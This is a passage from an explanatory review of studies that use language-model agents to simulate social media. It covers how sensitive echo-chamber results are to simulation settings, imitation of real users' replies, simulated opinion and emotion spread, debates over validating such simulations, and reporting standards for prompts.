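| Chance of a turn 50% instead of 30% | +0.068* | +0.103* | +0.108* | +0.107* |
| Memory of four rounds instead of two | −0.009 | +0.063* | +0.080* | +0.092* |
| Feed of ten posts instead of five | +0.001 | +0.010 | +0.015* | +0.008 |

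Activity level was the only setting that mattered for every model. The persona's format mattered most for GPT-5.2. Its agents chose the same kind of action in 99.7% of matched decisions whether the persona was written in bullets or prose, but with prose they directed more of their replies and reposts at agents with other opinions. With DeepSeek, prose reduced interaction across opinion groups by 7.4 percentage points. However, the formats differed in more than layout, because the bulleted persona gave the agent's opinion as a number from −2 to 2, while the prose persona used words such as "strongly oppose".

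Some of the audit's own results changed between its May and October papers. In the May paper, a larger feed raised GPT-5.2's assortativity from 0.247 to 0.277, and activity level made no significant difference. In the October paper, the larger feed had almost no effect, but activity level had a clear one. The papers used different statistical tests, but that cannot explain why the estimated effects changed.

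Ye and colleagues propose an "audit card" on which researchers state their claim, list the changes they will make, and decide before seeing the results how much variation the claim can tolerate. The researchers then classify the claim as robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation, or inconclusive. Ye and colleagues judged the claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate stably to be sensitive to implementation. They judged the echo chamber claim inconclusive because they had not defined how much separation counts as an echo chamber.

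The card requires researchers to judge which changes are relevant to their claim. A relevant condition that changes the result limits the claim's scope, while an irrelevant one that does so shows that the simulation is unreliable. Ye and colleagues classed feed size as irrelevant to their echo chamber, but Li and colleagues, like Larooij and Törnberg, studied the feed itself. Researchers could therefore present the same sensitivity as a finding or as a flaw in the simulation.

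### Imitating real users

Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2026), in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, compared generated posts with posts by particular people. They collected posts on X by American and German members of parliament from the first half of 2023, along with users' replies, and kept the most active accounts. A small model, Llama 3.2 3B, then wrote replies in the style of individual users. One version was prompted with examples of the user's earlier replies, and the other was also fine-tuned (trained further) on real replies.

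| Replies | English, prompt only | English, fine-tuned | German, prompt only | German, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the real reply (0 to 1) | 0.019 | 0.239 | 0.005 | 0.021 |
| Length relative to the real reply | 1.32 | 0.92 | 1.96 | 0.79 |
| Correlation in sentiment | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

Low word overlap is weak evidence of poor imitation, because a person could answer the same post in many ways and the score compares the simulated reply only with the one they wrote. Length and sentiment are fairer tests, and prompting alone matched the real replies poorly on both. Fine-tuning improved both measures in both languages, but the German replies remained further from the real ones than the English replies did. Münker and colleagues had about 17.8 million English replies and 185,000 German ones before filtering. They also warn that their sentiment tool is unreliable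 for German, so part of the gap may be measurement error.

Münker and colleagues conclude that prompting is often not enough, and that researchers should run a simulation only in the setting where they have fitted and tested its agents. Most of the simulations described so far rely on prompting alone. A larger model might need less training, but their experiment did not test this. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) also argues for comparing agents with users' actual behaviour instead of asking judges whether the text seems plausible.

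A separate classifier predicted whether a user would reply to a post. It was right 97% of the time in English and about 70% in German, but users had replied to half of the test posts, far more than they normally would. If a user replies to 10 of every 1,000 posts, a classifier with the English error rates would catch nearly all 10 but also predict replies to about 28 of the other 990. The simulated user would then reply almost four times as often as the real one. The training data also treated every post without a reply as one the user had chosen to ignore, though the user may never have seen it.

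### Simulated opinions and emotions

In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents*, Composta, Fontana and colleagues (2026) used the Y simulator and gave 100 agents political leanings, activity levels and degrees of toxicity from Twitter data on Italy's 2022 election. They ran eight combinations of model, starting network and feed ten times each, for 21 simulated days.

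They first compared how often supporters of four political coalitions replied to their own side. With the smaller model and Y's default feed, the median correlation between simulated and real shares was 0.85. But each correlation rests on only four numbers, one per coalition, so it has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant. About 91% of the correlations across all runs were not significant. Replies between coalitions gave twelve numbers per run and matched the real data less well, with median correlations between 0.17 and 0.4. For toxicity, only 2% to 3% of the correlations were significant, no more than chance would produce, even though each agent's prompt specified how hostile to be.

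Composta and colleagues set out to compare simulated opinion change with real data, but the comparison they made was with a formula. At the end of each simulated day, the language model chose a label for each active agent's opinion, from strongly opposed to strongly supportive. Alongside this they ran the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which people never entirely give up their original view:

new opinion = s × average opinion of contacts + (1 − s) × starting opinion

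Here s is the person's susceptibility to influence. If s is 0.6, somebody who starts at 1 and whose contacts average 0 moves to 0.4 and stays there as long as the contacts' opinions don't change.

Both methods moved most groups towards neutral positions. The formula moved them gradually and the language model in jumps, probably because the language model had only five labels to choose from. On civil rights, the formula predicted that the right-wing coalition would soften, but the coalition's agents did not move. The comparison included no measurements of Italians' opinions, so the partial agreement between the two models does not show that either resembles Italian voters. Agents almost never unfollowed anyone, so the network could not have protected their opinions.

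Qiang (2025), in *Emotion Diffusion in Real and Simulated Social Graphs*, compared replies on Reddit's world news forum with replies generated by a DeepSeek model. The Reddit network had about 9,000 users and over 13,000 ties, with hubs, loops and tight clusters. The simulated network consisted of isolated chains with no clustering. The program fixed this structure in advance by creating 100 separate chains of four new users, in which one user replied to the next, so the network would have 400 users and 300 ties whatever the model wrote. Qiang nevertheless treats the lack of clustering as a limit of language models.

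Another of Qiang's experiments does show that the model leans toward positive replies. One agent posted a neutral message, and 31 others replied under instructions to stay neutral. A sentiment classifier rated 26 of the 31 replies as positive, along with nearly all the replies in the next round. Some of this may be politeness, which a classifier can mistake for positive emotion. Researchers simulating how anger or panic spreads would still have to correct for this positive lean.

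### Reproducing a pattern or matching the data

Researchers disagree about how much evidence of this kind a simulation needs. Larooij and Törnberg required their own minimal platform to reproduce only a few well-known patterns, but their 2025 review criticised how researchers validate such models. According to *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026), the review found that recent evaluations rely on some form of believability, with people judging whether a human could have written the agents' dialogue.

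The best argument for minimal models is that they can show what is sufficient to produce an outcome. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling showed that neighbourhoods can become sharply segregated even if residents want only a modest share of neighbours like themselves. His point was that strong prejudice is not required, so he did not need to match any particular city. Added detail can also make the cause harder to identify, and a model may fit data closely because researchers tuned its settings on the same data. For a platform that nobody has built, there are no data to match. Anthis and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper that simulations with language models are promising and already useful for pilot and exploratory studies.

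Those who want a calibrated match reply that researchers rarely stop at exploration. Researchers also use simulations to compare feeds or moderation rules, where the size and direction of each effect matter. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, point out that developers optimise agents to stay in character, whereas a person's decisions also depend on incentives, limited attention and institutions. An agent can explain a decision convincingly and still have reached it in the wrong way. They add that exposure rules and the order of turns can drive a collective result that looks like the agents' social behaviour. The echo-chamber audit supports this, since activity level affected every model.

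Different mechanisms can produce the same pattern, so a matching pattern cannot settle the dispute. Zhao and colleagues quote the philosopher Carl Craver's example of a slide rule, which multiplies numbers by adding lengths on two logarithmic scales. It gives the right answers, but most people do not multiply that way.

The party divide on Larooij and Törnberg's platform could likewise come from agents strongly preferring their own party when they choose whom to follow, or from two moderate preferences of about 3.4 to 1, first in reposting and then in following. If the platform let users follow people without reposting them first, 8% of ties would still cross party lines under the first explanation, and 1 / (1 + 3.4), or about 23%, under the second. Data from the original platform would fit both explanations equally well, so only the change to the platform would distinguish them.

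For this reason, Zhao and colleagues rate how well a simulation reproduces a pattern separately from how plausible its mechanism is. They ask researchers to state which part of the simulation corresponds to which real process. A simulation without such a mapping may predict well in familiar conditions, but researchers have no grounds for trusting its predictions about a new intervention.

Schelling's rule fits in a sentence and anyone can inspect it, but a language model's preferences are harder to inspect, so the case for minimal models is weaker with generative agents. Their simulations show that a particular model with a particular prompt is sufficient for the outcome, which is a much narrower claim. Calibration also has limits, as the gap between English and German shows. The most informative test is therefore to compare the effect of a change in the simulation with the effect of the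 same change on people, as Li, Wertz and colleagues attempted with their dose-adjusted comparison.

### What researchers leave out of their papers

These tests are possible only if others can rebuild the simulation. Since 2006, modellers have described rule-based simulations with the ODD protocol, a template that lists a model's entities, schedule and rules but has no section for prompts. *ODD+LLM* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) adds five blocks covering the agent's memory and actions, its persona, the language model and its settings, each call to the model, and validation. For each call, researchers record what information goes in, the exact text and its order, how the program turns the reply into an action, and what happens when the reply is unusable.

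In Ye and colleagues' game, the program counted a reply as defection if it was still unreadable after one retry. A persona format that led to more unreadable replies would therefore lower the measured cooperation rate even if the agents made the same choices.

Downes and colleagues examined 28 simulations published between 2023 and 2026 and asked whether a reader with the paper and its linked materials could rebuild each part without guessing. No paper fully specified its main call to the language model. The papers left 77% of the items on building prompts and interpreting replies at least partly unclear. About 85% of papers gave no rule for retrying after a bad reply, and 93% did not report how often replies failed. OASIS had the lowest score for its main call, 0.12 out of 2, while MOSAIC scored 1.13. Papers that drew conclusions for policy averaged 0.72, compared with 1.00 for papers that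 claimed to explain a mechanism, though the policy papers tended to describe more complex systems.

Downes and colleagues also rebuilt a published experiment in which 24 agents had to agree on one of two letters. They varied six details, including the format of the agents' memory and the handling of unreadable replies. In their baseline, 35% of runs settled on the letter M. Five of the changes left this share between 30% and 55%, within the range of chance for 20 runs. The original prompt told the model to predict a player's choice as an outside observer. When the sixth change addressed the model as the player instead, all 20 runs settled on M, about three times faster. The original paper states the observer instruction, but a reader could easily miss it. The rebuilt experiment used a different language model, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

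One person scored all 28 papers, so the percentages are approximate. Downes and colleagues have not yet tested whether their template helps others rebuild a simulation correctly.
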